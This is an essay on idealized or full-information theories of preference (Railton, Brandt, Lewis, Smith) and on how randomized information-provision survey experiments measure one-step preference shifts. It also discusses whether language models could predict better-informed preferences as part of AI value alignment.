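# Testing Predictions of Better-Informed Preferences with Randomized Information Experiments

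## Idealized preferences and the part of them that can be tested

An idealized preference is what a person would prefer under better conditions than the actual ones, such as full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Philosophers use idealized preferences to explain what is good for people, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) hope to use them to decide what a very capable machine should aim at. For example, a voter who believes that foreign aid takes a quarter of the national budget might want her government to cut it. After reading that the true share is about 1 percent, she might want a smaller cut, or none, when an interviewer asks her again. Her preference would have changed because a belief did, while her values, as far as anyone can tell, stayed the same.

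Whether her second answer is closer to what she "really" wants depends on what an idealized preference is, and philosophers disagree about that. The change in her answer is easier to measure. In an information-provision experiment, researchers give a fact to a random part of the sample and compare that group's beliefs and preferences with those of the rest, so they can measure the change in thousands of people at once. No experiment can measure how people's preferences would change if they had full information.

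### Full-information theories

On a full-information theory, a person's good or reasons depend on what that person would want if fully informed. In a LessWrong essay, the pseudonymous co-author crazy88 traces the idea back at least to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered identifying a man's future good with what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Mistaken desires motivate the idea. Someone who mistakes a glass of bleach for water wants to drink what is in the glass, but hardly anyone would say that drinking it is good for him.

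Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), turned the idea into a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, although it belongs to no particular school of therapy. A person confronts a desire with the relevant facts, repeatedly and vividly, at a suitable time. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add that the person must be alert and have no doubt that the information is true, and that science must already have established it. The notes also raise two problems. The procedure excludes facts that science has not yet established, even though they are just as true, and exposure to truths may not correct people's desires. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, which a survey experiment can begin to answer.

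Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, dropped the limit on information. He imagined A+, an actual person A who has been given unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own constitution, circumstances and history and of the laws that govern them. He identified A's good with what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place, rather than with what A+ wants for himself. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids even though he knows how distasteful Lonnie will find them. For Railton, the facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make the liquids good for him, and they explain Lonnie-Plus's wish rather than the other way round.

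The account relies on A+'s advice to A, rather than on what A+ wants for himself, because A+ already has all the information, whereas A may badly need some. In crazy88's example, a person who wants to go to a film has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no desire to. In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith names the two ways of using an ideal self. On the advice model, a person has reason to do what her ideal self would want her to do in her actual, imperfect circumstances. On the example model, she has reason to do what her ideal self wants to do in ideal circumstances. Smith finds the example model implausible.

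A survey is closer to the example model. It asks a voter who has read the budget figure what she now wants, not what she would advise her uninformed self to want. For foreign aid this hardly matters, because both versions of her are considering the same aid budget. It would matter if the question were whether she would like to read a leaflet on public spending, since she might not want to read it now but still advise her uninformed self to.

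David Lewis's account concerns value in general, while Railton's concerns one person's good. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, counts a thing as a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains Lewis's terms. To value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking in this sense. Conditions are ideal when we are imaginatively acquainted with the thing in question. "We" may, in the limiting case, mean the speaker alone. This account emphasizes imaginative acquaintance over knowledge of statistics. A budget percentage does little to acquaint anyone imaginatively with foreign aid, but an hour of film from a clinic that aid pays for might do much more, even if it taught the viewer no new figure.

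Michael Smith, who debated these theories with Lewis in the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), requires idealized desires to be more than well informed. Each person's desires must also form a coherent and unified set, and everyone's must converge. He argued that if people's desires still differed after idealization, they would be too arbitrary to justify anything. Railton doesn't require convergence, because he expects people's interests to differ with their constitution and circumstances. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now concedes that his own argument for convergence, published thirty years earlier, failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each bring all their beliefs into balance and find satisfying grounds for rejecting the other's premises. To say which of them reasoned badly,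 one would already have to know what is desirable, which is what the argument was meant to establish. Smith still holds the dispositional theory and now tries to support it with an argument from the nature of agency.

Critics have objected to these theories on several grounds. One of the most recent objections is in Zhuang (2025), *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Defenders and critics both face the practical difficulty that no one has ever observed A+.

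### One step and many steps

Every day, people meet someone who has just learned something. A one-step idealization is a single limited improvement in a person's situation, such as learning one relevant fact, with everything else unchanged. The voter has taken one such step. She has not learned what the aid buys or whether it works, and she reasons no better and is no less tired than before.

P0 is a person's present preference, P1 is her preference after one improvement, and Pn is her preference after n improvements, each starting from the person as she is after the previous one. If a preference is a number, such as support for aid on a scale from 0 (cut it sharply) to 10 (raise it sharply), the first improvement changes it by P1 − P0. P̂0, P̂1 and P̂n are a model's predictions of P0, P1 and Pn, and the model's error after n improvements is P̂n − Pn.

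Railton proposed the chain of steps in reply to the worry that A+ is too ill-defined to want anything in particular. In a footnote, he observes that we seem to have fairly definite answers about how someone's desires would change if a few beliefs changed. If Lonnie were told about the milk, for example, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can come about through a sequence of small ones. Railton therefore suggests that whatever supports our answers about small changes might also support an extrapolation all the way to A+, if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end. He calls this a big "if". Ten facts can arrive in 3,628,800 different orders, and if order matters, P10 could be a different preference for each. Strictly, then, Pn is well defined only once someone has specified the improvements and their order.

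In the same footnote, Railton makes a second suggestion, based on the observation that beliefs and desires tend to vary together. People who differ markedly in how they want to live usually differ in what they believe, and as their beliefs grow more alike, so do their desires. With a general theory of this co-variation, one could work out a person's informed desires directly, without imagining A+. No psychologist has produced that theory. A language model trained on an enormous record of what people believe and want may be a rough substitute that predicts informed desires without explaining them, and much of the interest in testing such models on P1 comes from this possibility.

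P1 and a distant Pn differ partly in the time needed to produce them. A researcher can show one fact to a thousand people in an afternoon. Showing them a thousand facts would take months, during which they would forget some of the facts, change jobs, make friends and follow the news. No researcher can give anyone unlimited imagination. Railton warns that giving a person the information and capacities needed to reveal her interests may also disturb the psychology under study. He notes that even asking people about their preferences tends to affect the preferences they express. He thinks this calls for caution and for what he terms a "perturbation theory", but he does not think it is a sufficient ground for scepticism about interests.

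### How a randomized group reveals P1

Asking the same voter before and after she reads the fact can mismeasure P1 − P0. She may stand by her first answer to be consistent, and if weeks pass between the interviews, a scandal at the aid ministry may change her answer more than the fact does. Randomization avoids both problems. The researcher assigns people by lot to a treatment group, which reads the fact, or a control group, which does not. Because chance alone decides who goes into which group, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. The control group's mean answer estimates the mean of P0, and the treatment group's estimates the mean of P1. The difference between them estimates the average treatment effect, which is the difference in mean outcome that the treatment causes across a group.

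A small example shows why this is useful. Suppose someone knew how each of six voters would answer both with and without the fact, which no researcher could ever know.

| Voter | Without the fact (P0) | With the fact (P1) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| E | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| F | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The true average treatment effect is 1 point, but the researcher sees only one answer from each voter. If random assignment puts A, D and F in the treatment group, she records 5, 7 and 0 there, a mean of 4, and 3, 1 and 4 in the control group, a mean of about 2.7. Her estimate is 1.3, close to the true effect. If B, C and F are treated instead, the treated mean is about 1.7 and the control mean is 4, so her estimate is −2.3, as if the fact had reduced support for aid. There are twenty ways to split six voters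 into two groups of three, and the estimates from all twenty average exactly 1. Randomization removes systematic bias, but only a larger sample reduces the random error. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers whose standard deviation is 2.5 points, the standard error of the estimate is √(2.5²/1,000 + 2.5²/1,000), or about 0.11, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an estimate of 1 point.

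Voter F wanted to spend even less after learning how little the country spends. The shift in F's row is an individual treatment effect, the difference that the treatment makes to one person. This kind of experiment cannot measure it, because F either reads the fact or does not. An average shift of +1 could come from everyone moving up by 1 point or from this mixture of large moves, no move and a move backwards.

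The control group also addresses part of Railton's worry about disturbance. Both groups face the same interviewer and the same question, so any effect of merely being asked cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The difference still includes any effect of how the fact is presented, because only one group receives the fact.

### Asking a language model for the same step

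A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. To make one predict the experiment's result, a researcher writes a persona, a description of a person for the model to answer as, such as a 54-year-old woman who lives in a small town in Ohio, left school at 18 and votes Republican. She puts the survey question, word for word, below the persona, and the model's answer is P̂0. She then opens a new conversation, so that the first answer cannot affect the second, gives the same persona, adds the sentence about aid's share of the budget and asks the question again. This answer is P̂1. She repeats the pair several times because a model's answers vary from run to run. To represent the electorate, she does the same for hundreds of personas whose ages, incomes and votes match those of the human sample. The mean of P̂1 − P̂0 is the model's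 prediction of the average treatment effect, which she can compare with the effect that the experiment found.

Unlike the voter, the model answers under both conditions. It therefore produces a complete row of the table for every persona, but the experiment can check only the column means. The researcher can also give the model a second fact, or a hundred, or instruct it to answer as the same woman would after a year of careful study. The resulting P̂n reads as fluently as P̂1, but there is no treatment group to compare it with.

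### Why anyone wants the predictions

A machine that simply served the voter's first request would be acting on a belief that was wrong by a factor of twenty-five. Worries like this have led some researchers to doubt that AI should aim at people's present preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences change over time and with context, and that people construct them from reasons and values. They add that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems follow normative standards that suit each system's social role and that the people concerned have negotiated, rather than idealized preferences. But one can accept much of their diagnosis and conclude instead that the machine should work from better preferences than the present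 ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed this in 2004 under the name "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together. A machine would work out what humanity would want under those conditions, and the result would guide the design of a more powerful machine. The essay by crazy88 and a co-author discusses the proposal alongside Railton's theory and considers one way of carrying it out for a single person. The machine would simulate many versions of that person, starting from different times in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would then form a parliament that votes and trades on what to do. The essay also quotes a variant from Nick Tarleton, in which each person's preferences go through "factual correction and reflection" before the extrapolated people negotiate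 with one another.

A commenter on the essay describes how this would work. The AI first builds a model that predicts a person's decisions. An accurate model of the man with the bleach will predict that he drinks it, so accuracy alone doesn't help him. But if the values in the model can be separated from the beliefs, the AI can replace his beliefs with its own better ones and run the model again, and it will then predict that he asks for water. Like the foreign-aid case, this involves correcting one false belief, though the stakes are higher. The commenter also considers longer deliberation, fuller self-knowledge and perhaps some choices about modifying oneself, each of which takes the simulation further from anything a survey has measured. The commenter grants that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that getting coherent advice from it is not a trivial problem.

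The essay argues that such a simulation has to meet a lower standard than a theory of value does. Railton and Lewis were saying what value is, so a single convincing counterexample can refute them. Yudkowsky proposes a method for finding out what people value, which can be useful if it is reasonably accurate. That is a fair defence, but it depends entirely on how accurate the method is. A philosopher can define a person's good by what A+ would want without observing A+, but anyone who means to act on P̂n needs some idea of how far it lies from Pn.

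Experiments supply that kind of knowledge only near the start of the chain, where a researcher can compare the average of P̂1 with the average of P1 for each fact tested. Does a model's accuracy at P1 give us reason to trust it at Pn? How does its error grow from P1 to Pn, when each simulated step starts from the previous step's result, including any mistakes?

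## Experiments that give people a single fact

Comparing a treatment group with a control group shows how much a fact changes people's preferences on average, but not why. If voters who have read the true figure for foreign aid want the same cuts as voters who have not, they may have skimmed past the figure or disbelieved it, and so be no better informed. Or they may have accepted it and still wanted the cuts. A researcher who asks only about cuts cannot distinguish these explanations, so the standard design also measures beliefs.

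Economists have done much of the work of standardizing experiments that give people a single fact. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews their use in research on taxes, inflation, schooling, health and immigration, and gives advice on each stage of an experiment.

### The standard design

The researcher first asks everyone in the sample what they already believe. For foreign aid, she asks what percentage of the federal budget it takes. She asks for a number rather than a choice between "very low" and "very high" because she can compare a number with the official figure, and because two people who both guess 10 percent may disagree about whether that is high. She may also ask how sure people are, to distinguish those who are firmly mistaken from those who have never thought about the question. Some researchers pay for accurate answers. In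 several studies, payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' stated beliefs, for example about unemployment, so part of that gap probably reflected party loyalty rather than belief. But payment also gives people a reason to look the answer up.

From these first answers, the prior beliefs, the researcher can predict which way each person should revise their estimate. A voter who guessed 25 percent should revise downwards, and one who guessed half a percent should revise slightly upwards. For some facts, many people guess too high and many others too low. When Cruces, Perez-Truglia and Tetaz (2013) told people where they stood in the income distribution, some learned that they were richer than they had thought and others that they were poorer. In such an experiment, the average belief might hardly change even if everyone learned something, and the researcher would need the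 prior beliefs to see this.

Researchers then randomly assign participants to a treatment or control group. Those in the treatment group read the fact, usually in a sentence or two of neutral wording that names the source, and sometimes see it on a chart beside their own guesses. When researchers can choose among several true facts, a figure far from what participants believe can teach them more, but they may not believe it if it is too far away.

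The control group may read nothing or a different true fact. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) gave each group a different genuine professional forecast of the chance of a recession. With this design, everyone thinks about recessions, and even people whose first guess was about right have something to revise. The design is harder to use for foreign aid, because there is only one true figure for its share of the budget. When the control group reads nothing, most of the evidence comes from the people who were most wrong to begin with.

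The researcher then asks both groups about their beliefs again. For a plain fact like the aid figure, this mainly checks whether people paid attention and believed what they read. Some may just repeat the number they were shown, so Haaland and colleagues recommend asking at least one question on a different scale. They cite two studies that tested whether asking twice biases the results, and both found little sign that it does.

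The researcher then asks about the preference itself, such as whether the government should cut aid. Many experiments also measure an action that takes more commitment than answering a question, such as signing a petition or giving real money to a campaign group. This is partly to guard against demand effects, where people change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants to hear. A few link the treatment to behaviour outside the survey, such as voting or selling a house.

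A follow-up survey, typically one to eight weeks later, repeats the questions without repeating the fact. Effects on beliefs usually shrink in the meantime.

### From fact to belief, and from belief to preference

The design separates a fact's effect on a belief from the changed belief's effect on a preference.

Economists often summarize the first link with a learning rate, the fraction of the distance between a person's prior belief and the new information that she travels after reading it. A voter who guessed 25 percent, learned that the answer was 1 percent and now says 13 has covered 12 of the 24 points, a rate of 0.5. Across a whole sample, researchers estimate the rate with this equation:

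change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × (treatment × gap) + β₂ × treatment + β₃ × gap + error

Here "treatment" is 1 for people who read the fact and 0 for everyone else, and "gap" is the true figure minus the person's prior belief. The learning rate is β₁. The β₃ term accounts for the fact that people in the control group also drift towards the truth, perhaps because they think harder the second time or because they mistyped their first answer. Without it, the researcher would attribute some of this drift to the information. If people follow Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief using evidence) and certain other assumptions about how they reason hold, β₁ is the weight they give to the new information and 1 − β₁ is the weight they give to their old belief.

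Learning rates vary widely. In the experiments that Haaland and colleagues tabulate, people moved 0.62 of the way to the true ratio of government debt to national income, 0.39 of the way to a professional forecast of inflation, and almost 0.9 of the way to the true figures when they learned how their potential earnings would rank in different cities. But students who learned what graduates in each subject earn moved their expectations of their own earnings by only 0.08 of the gap in one experiment and 0.34 in another. A low rate need not be a mistake, because a student may accept the average and still have good reason to expect to earn more or less than it.

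The second link needs a different calculation. In a hypothetical experiment on foreign aid, the control group believes on average that aid takes 25 percent of the budget, and 60 percent of the group want to cut it. The treatment group, after reading the true figure, believes on average that aid takes 10 percent, and 54 percent want to cut it. The fact has reduced the average belief by 15 percentage points and support for cuts by 6 percentage points. Dividing 6 by 15 gives a 0.4-point drop in support for each one-point drop in belief.

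Separating the two links lets the researcher distinguish failures that would otherwise look the same. If the belief had not moved, support for cuts would have stayed at 60 percent, and the experiment would have taught her nothing about how the preference depends on the belief. But if the belief had moved by 15 points and support had still not changed, she would have good evidence that the preference did not depend on that belief.

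### When the ratio is causal

Because of the lottery, the 15 points and the 6 points are, apart from chance, effects of reading the fact. Economists call their ratio, 0.4, an instrumental-variable estimate, and it measures the effect of the belief only under further conditions. The fact has to change the belief, since otherwise there would be no change to divide by. It also has to affect support for cuts only by changing that belief, which is called the exclusion restriction.

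The exclusion restriction is easy to break. Suppose the aid figure also leaves some voters thinking that their government is less wasteful than they had assumed, and this alone lowers support for cuts by 2 points. Then only 4 of the 6 points come from the belief about the budget share, and the true ratio is 4/15, or about 0.27. Researchers call such side effects cross-learning. In one experiment, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues found that people who received information about inflation also changed their expectations of economic growth. A researcher can ask about the other beliefs too, which will at least reveal the problem. She can also give both groups the same information about those beliefs, but this may distract people from the fact being studied.

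Errors in measuring the belief also distort the ratio. If 5 of the 15 points came from people who repeated the figure without believing it, the real change in belief was 10 points and the ratio should be 0.6.

People must also revise their beliefs in the same direction. If half the sample lowered its guess by 20 points and the other half raised it by 20, the average change would be zero even though everyone's belief had moved, and the ratio would be meaningless. The researcher would then have to use prior beliefs to separate the two halves and analyse each on its own.

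Even a ratio that meets all these conditions gives the most weight to people whose beliefs changed most, so a voter who had guessed 2 percent contributes almost nothing to it. The effect per point also need not be the same for a fall from 25 to 10 percent as for a fall from 10 to 1. Ratios like this are most useful for comparing experiments on a common scale. For example, Bottan and Perez-Truglia (2020) found that raising homeowners' expected house-price growth by 1 percentage point lowered their chance of selling within six months by 2.5 percentage points.

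### What the experiments found

In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen Americans a fact about a policy area, such as how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid or which way the crime rate was moving, and then asked about spending on aid or on prisons. Both facts significantly changed people's views. The effect was greatest among those who already knew the most about politics, probably because knowing more about politics makes it easier to see what a new fact implies.

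Later experiments found that such effects are far from universal. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) recruited about 4,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Their treatment contained much more than one fact. Respondents entered their household income and saw what share of households earned more. They also saw what they would have earned if incomes had grown equally for everyone since 1980, and a chart showing faster economic growth in periods with high top tax rates. Finally, they learned that the estate tax, the federal tax on what people leave when they die, affected only the largest 0.1 percent of estates.

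The table gives results for some of the yes-or-no questions. Its last column compares each change with the difference between liberals and conservatives in the control group.

| Question | Control group | Change with treatment | Change as a share of the liberal–conservative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points | 37% |
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12.0 points | 54% |
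| Raise taxes on millionaires | 74.0% | +5.0 points | 11% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3.3 points | 10% |
| Plan to vote Democrat in 2012 | 52.9% | +1.5 points | 2% |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +35.7 points | 204% |

People became considerably more worried about inequality, but their views on what to do about it changed little. Support for food stamps and for tax credits to low earners did not rise significantly. The average tax rate people wanted for the richest 1 percent rose by less than 1 percentage point, from about 30 percent. Support for a higher estate tax, however, tripled.

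The sample was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and 20 percent of the treatment group abandoned the survey, compared with 9 percent of the control group. This difference could have made the two groups less comparable. But the people who finished looked similar in both groups, and none of the main effects changed sign when Kuziemko and colleagues assumed that everyone who left would have answered like a typical liberal, or like a typical conservative.

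They then tested the estate tax alone on 1,777 new respondents. One group saw the original slide, which included a photograph of a mansion and a remark that the tax can help to level the playing field. Another saw four dry sentences about who pays. In the control group, 21 percent supported increasing the tax. The original slide raised support by 28.9 points and the dry sentences raised it by 10.9. The fact therefore had an effect on its own, but the slide's presentation accounts for a good deal of the headline result.

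This follow-up also allows a check of the exclusion restriction, because the researchers asked what share of people who die leave an estate that is subject to the tax. In the control group, 12 percent chose the right answer from a list, fewer than random guessing would produce. The dry sentences raised this by 37.5 points and the original slide by 31.6. The effect on support per point of correct belief, calculated as before, is 0.29 points for the dry version and 0.91 for the original. If both had worked only by correcting that belief, the ratios would have been about equal. The original slide raised support more despite correcting fewer people, so the photograph or the remark about fairness must also have raised support. The threefold difference between the ratios is hard to explain by the crudeness of the belief measure, which records only whether people chose the right answer.

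Haaland and colleagues cite an experiment on social mobility by Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso (2018) as another case in which beliefs changed but policy preferences did not. About 8,600 people in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Sweden took part. The treatment group watched two short animations with the message that poor children are extremely likely to stay poor and rich children to stay rich. The treatment added 9.7 percentage points to respondents' estimate of the chance that a child born in the poorest fifth of families would remain there. The effect on an index averaging their standardized answers to nine questions about redistribution was 0.013, with a standard error of 0.009.

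That average combines different responses from left and right. Both sides became more pessimistic about mobility, by 10 points on the left and 11 on the right, but left-wing respondents moved 0.05 towards redistribution on the index while right-wing respondents did not move. The animations also gave no figures. Many Europeans were already too pessimistic about poor children's chances, and the message may have pushed their beliefs further from the truth, in which case any change in their preferences did not come from being better informed.

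Experiments that gave people different facts about immigration have had different effects on their attitudes. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) told Americans the true share of immigrants in the population, about 12 percent, and attitudes to immigration barely changed. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) combined the same figure with other official statistics about immigrants, including their unemployment rate, and attitudes towards immigrants improved. Haaland and Roth (2020) gave people research evidence that low-skilled immigration had not harmed the labour market. Respondents became more optimistic about its effects on the labour market by 17.1 percent of a standard deviation, and more favourable to low-skilled immigration by nearly as much, 14.1 percent of a standard deviation.

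### Typical sizes

That last result is unusual. In their review, Haaland and colleagues conclude that information typically changes attitudes and behaviour much less than it changes beliefs, and that it is not uncommon to find no effect on the main outcome even when the belief has clearly changed. They advise researchers to recruit enough people for at least an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which takes about 700 people in each group.

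With 700 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/700 + 1/700), or 0.053 standard deviations. For the experiment to reach statistical significance four times out of five, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.15 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the effect would have to be 7.5 points. The 6-point fall in the invented foreign-aid experiment would be a respectable result by the standards of this literature, but an experiment of the recommended minimum size would fail to detect it nearly four times in ten.

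### Why some facts move preferences and others do not

Telling people a fact does little to change their beliefs when those beliefs are already about right. In a survey that Kuziemko and colleagues cite, 73 percent of Americans could identify the minimum wage. People in one of their pilots guessed that top earners paid an average income tax rate of 29.1 percent, when the true figure was 26.4 percent. Many people were wrong about the estate tax, however. In figures from Slemrod (2006), 49 percent of respondents thought that most families had to pay it, when the truth was one estate in a thousand.

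Correcting a large mistake does not always change preferences, though. Kuklinski and colleagues told Americans who receives welfare and how small a share of the federal budget it takes. Respondents had been very wrong about both, but their preferences did not change. The foreign-aid experiment seems similar and did change preferences, so the size of the error cannot explain the different results. People who dislike welfare may do so because of what they think it does to recipients or, as Kuziemko and colleagues suggest, because of racial stereotypes. In either case, cost would not be the reason for their view, even if they mentioned it when asked. Similarly, people may cite the number of immigrants when that is not the reason for their views on immigration.

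A fact can also be relevant to a policy but give people a reason to support it only if they hold several other beliefs. Learning that inequality has grown is a reason to raise taxes on millionaires only for someone who thinks that inequality is bad, that the tax would reduce it and that the government would use the money well. Someone who worried about ordinary families needs hardly any further beliefs to support raising the estate tax after learning that one estate in a thousand pays it, because that fact is about the policy itself. The facts about inequality concern a problem that the policy might or might not solve.

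A separate experiment supports this explanation. In the main experiment, the treatment lowered the share of people who trusted the government by 2.9 points, from 15.8 percent, presumably because some of them blamed politicians for the inequality they had just read about. Kuziemko and colleagues suspected that this distrust was holding back support for redistribution, so they ran another experiment with 899 people, in which the treatment group answered questions designed to remind them of what they disliked about politicians. Trust fell by 5.8 points, and support also fell for food stamps, public housing and aid to the poor, but not for the minimum wage, which employers pay. Information about inequality therefore seems to have made people want something done about it while also reducing their trust in the politicians who would have to act.

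Another experiment directly gave people some of the information they lacked. Respondents first drew up a monthly budget for a poor family of the same size as their own. Those who did only this became more concerned about poverty, but their views on policy changed little. Others also saw what a full-time worker on the minimum wage earns and how much food stamps add. Their support for food stamps, public housing and a higher minimum wage rose, without any significant increase in their concern about poverty. For most of these policies, the effect was only about 10 to 15 percent of the gap between liberals and conservatives.

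The same fact may also lead different people to different conclusions. On social mobility, a left-wing respondent who learns that poor children stay poor may infer that the government should help them. A right-wing respondent who thinks that government is part of the problem may accept the fact without drawing that conclusion. Both have processed the information, and a full-information theorist could say that each person's preference changed or stayed the same as the theory allows, given their other beliefs. An experiment that supplies only one fact cannot show whether the two would still differ if those other beliefs were corrected too.

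### The "no change" baseline

These results make prediction look easier than it is. If most facts barely change most policy preferences, a forecaster can do well by always predicting no change. A language model that ignored the fact altogether would make this same forecast (P̂1 = P̂0).

The figures from Kuziemko and colleagues show how strong this baseline can be. Their treatment raised the share of the sample who were very concerned about inequality by 10 percentage points. Suppose a forecaster who knows this predicts that support for taxing millionaires, for a higher minimum wage and for the Democrats will also rise by 10 points each. The real changes were 5.0, 3.3 and 1.5 points, so he would get every direction right but be wrong by 6.7 points on average. Someone who predicted no change would be wrong by only 3.3 points on average.

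Adding the estate tax question brings the average errors over the four questions almost level, at 11.4 points for "no change" and 11.5 for the forecaster. "No change" misses the estate tax effect by 35.7 points, and the forecaster misses it by 25.7. If each error is squared before averaging, so that large misses count for more, the forecaster does much better, with an average of 201 against 328 for "no change". A single fact with a large effect can therefore reverse the ranking, and so can the choice of scoring method.

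A fairer test reports accuracy relative to the baseline. One common measure is

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecast) / (mean squared error of "no change")

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as predicting "no change" scores 0, and a worse forecast scores below 0. The forecaster scores about −2.7 on the first three questions and 0.39 on all four together.

Counting how often a forecast gets the direction right has the same problem. When the true effect is close to zero, whether the measured effect is positive or negative depends largely on chance, so even someone who knew the true effect would often predict the wrong direction. With 700 people in each group, if the true effect is zero, the measured effect will still be on average about 4 percent of a standard deviation away from zero, in either direction.

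A useful test for a language model therefore needs both facts that change preferences and facts that don't, and the model should predict which are which before anyone runs the experiment. Predicting a large shift for the estate tax and a small one for the minimum wage would be evidence that the model has captured something about how people's preferences depend on their beliefs, but predicting small shifts for everything would not, even if its average error were low. The baseline of predicting no change also becomes less accurate as people learn more facts. If twenty facts each raised support for aid by 1 point and the effects added up, the baseline would be off by only 1 point for each fact but by 20 points for someone who had learned all of them.

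## When a shift after reading a fact counts as idealization

A forecaster who correctly predicts how voters will respond to the aid figure has predicted a change in their survey answers. That change is a step towards their better-informed preferences only if several other conditions hold. Voters must believe and understand the fact, and it must not mislead them by leaving out other facts that matter. They must have changed their minds rather than tried to please the researcher, and the content of the fact must have changed them, rather than the mention of foreign aid. The shift should also last as long as the new belief does. Researchers have designs that check most of these conditions reasonably well, but missing facts are much harder to deal with.

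### Answers meant to please the researcher

A voter who has read the aid figure may say she opposes cuts only because she guesses that the researcher wants her to. This demand effect changes her answer but not her preference.

In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration*, an experiment with 3,130 participants, Haaland and Roth (2019) guarded against participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. They surveyed the same people again and disguised the link to the first survey, a design known as an obfuscated follow-up. A market research company sent its usual generic invitation, which mentioned only the pay and the expected length. The new survey had a different layout and consent form, and it asked about the respondents themselves, then taxes and redistribution, and immigration only at the end. People who had read the research evidence in the first survey were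 still more favourable to low-skilled immigration than the control group. Neither group was given anything to read about immigration in the follow-up, so unless the people who had read the evidence recognized the study, they had no more reason than the control group to think that the researchers wanted a particular answer.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) deliberately tried to produce demand effects. They repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told a random part of each sample what the researchers expected to find. In one experiment, respondents read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article emphasized the group's right to free speech. Knowing the hypothesis did not change the results of any of the five experiments. When people were also paid to confirm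 the hypothesis, the results sometimes changed, but not on average. One likely reason is that each respondent sees only one version of a survey and has to guess what the other contains to work out which answer would help.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, estimated how large demand effects could be in 11 standard tasks from experimental economics. They told some participants that they expected people who saw these instructions to choose a high number, for example, and told others that they expected a low one. The two groups' choices differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. As a World Bank blog post on the study notes, most of these differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a stronger message, which asked for a high or low choice as a favour, produced differences averaging about 0.6.

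A difference of 0.13 is close to the effects on preferences, about 0.15, that experiments often look for when they give people a fact. But this comparison exaggerates the danger, because the 0.13 is the difference between people whom researchers pushed in opposite directions, and ordinary respondents are not told what the researcher expects. More recently, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested explicit hints about the hypothesis on 2,254 people and found no evidence of such effects. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of the evidence by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that their potential impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. Haaland and colleagues still expect more trouble on sensitive subjects, where respondents may care more about pleasing the researcher. Immigration and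 welfare are plausibly among these, so a disguised follow-up is worthwhile there.

### Attention without information

Reading the aid figure also makes a voter think about aid. She may remember a famine appeal and become more generous without having learned anything, an effect psychologists call priming. A full-information theorist need not dismiss this effect altogether, because in Brandt's procedure people attend vividly to the facts, including facts they already know. But Brandt wanted them to attend to all the relevant facts, and a survey that reminds a voter of a famine may not remind her of the aid that officials stole.

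Asking everyone to guess the figure beforehand makes both groups think about the topic. An active control group, which reads a different true fact, makes the groups' experiences more similar still. Although most statistics have only one true value, Settele (2022), in *How Do Beliefs About the Gender Wage Gap Affect the Demand*, found a statistic for which two official American surveys give very different values. The statistic was women's average pay for every $100 men earn, among 45-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who work 40 hours a week. It is $74 in one survey and $94 in the other, partly because of chance differences between their samples and partly because of differences in procedure, such as how they record very high incomes. Settele's 4,065 American participants first guessed the figure. One random group then saw $74 on a chart beside their own guess, another saw $94, and a third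 saw no figure.

People who had seen $74 later estimated women's pay in related groups, such as younger workers or mothers, at about $13 less than people who had seen $94 did. Respondents therefore carried over about 0.65 of the $20 difference between the figures. The $74 group was also more likely to consider the gap large, by 0.6 standard deviations, and to consider it a problem, by 0.4. Their support was 0.2 standard deviations higher for government action in general, and 0.1 higher for stricter equal-pay laws and for affirmative action programmes. Settele found no significant difference in support for gender quotas, pay transparency within companies or childcare subsidies.

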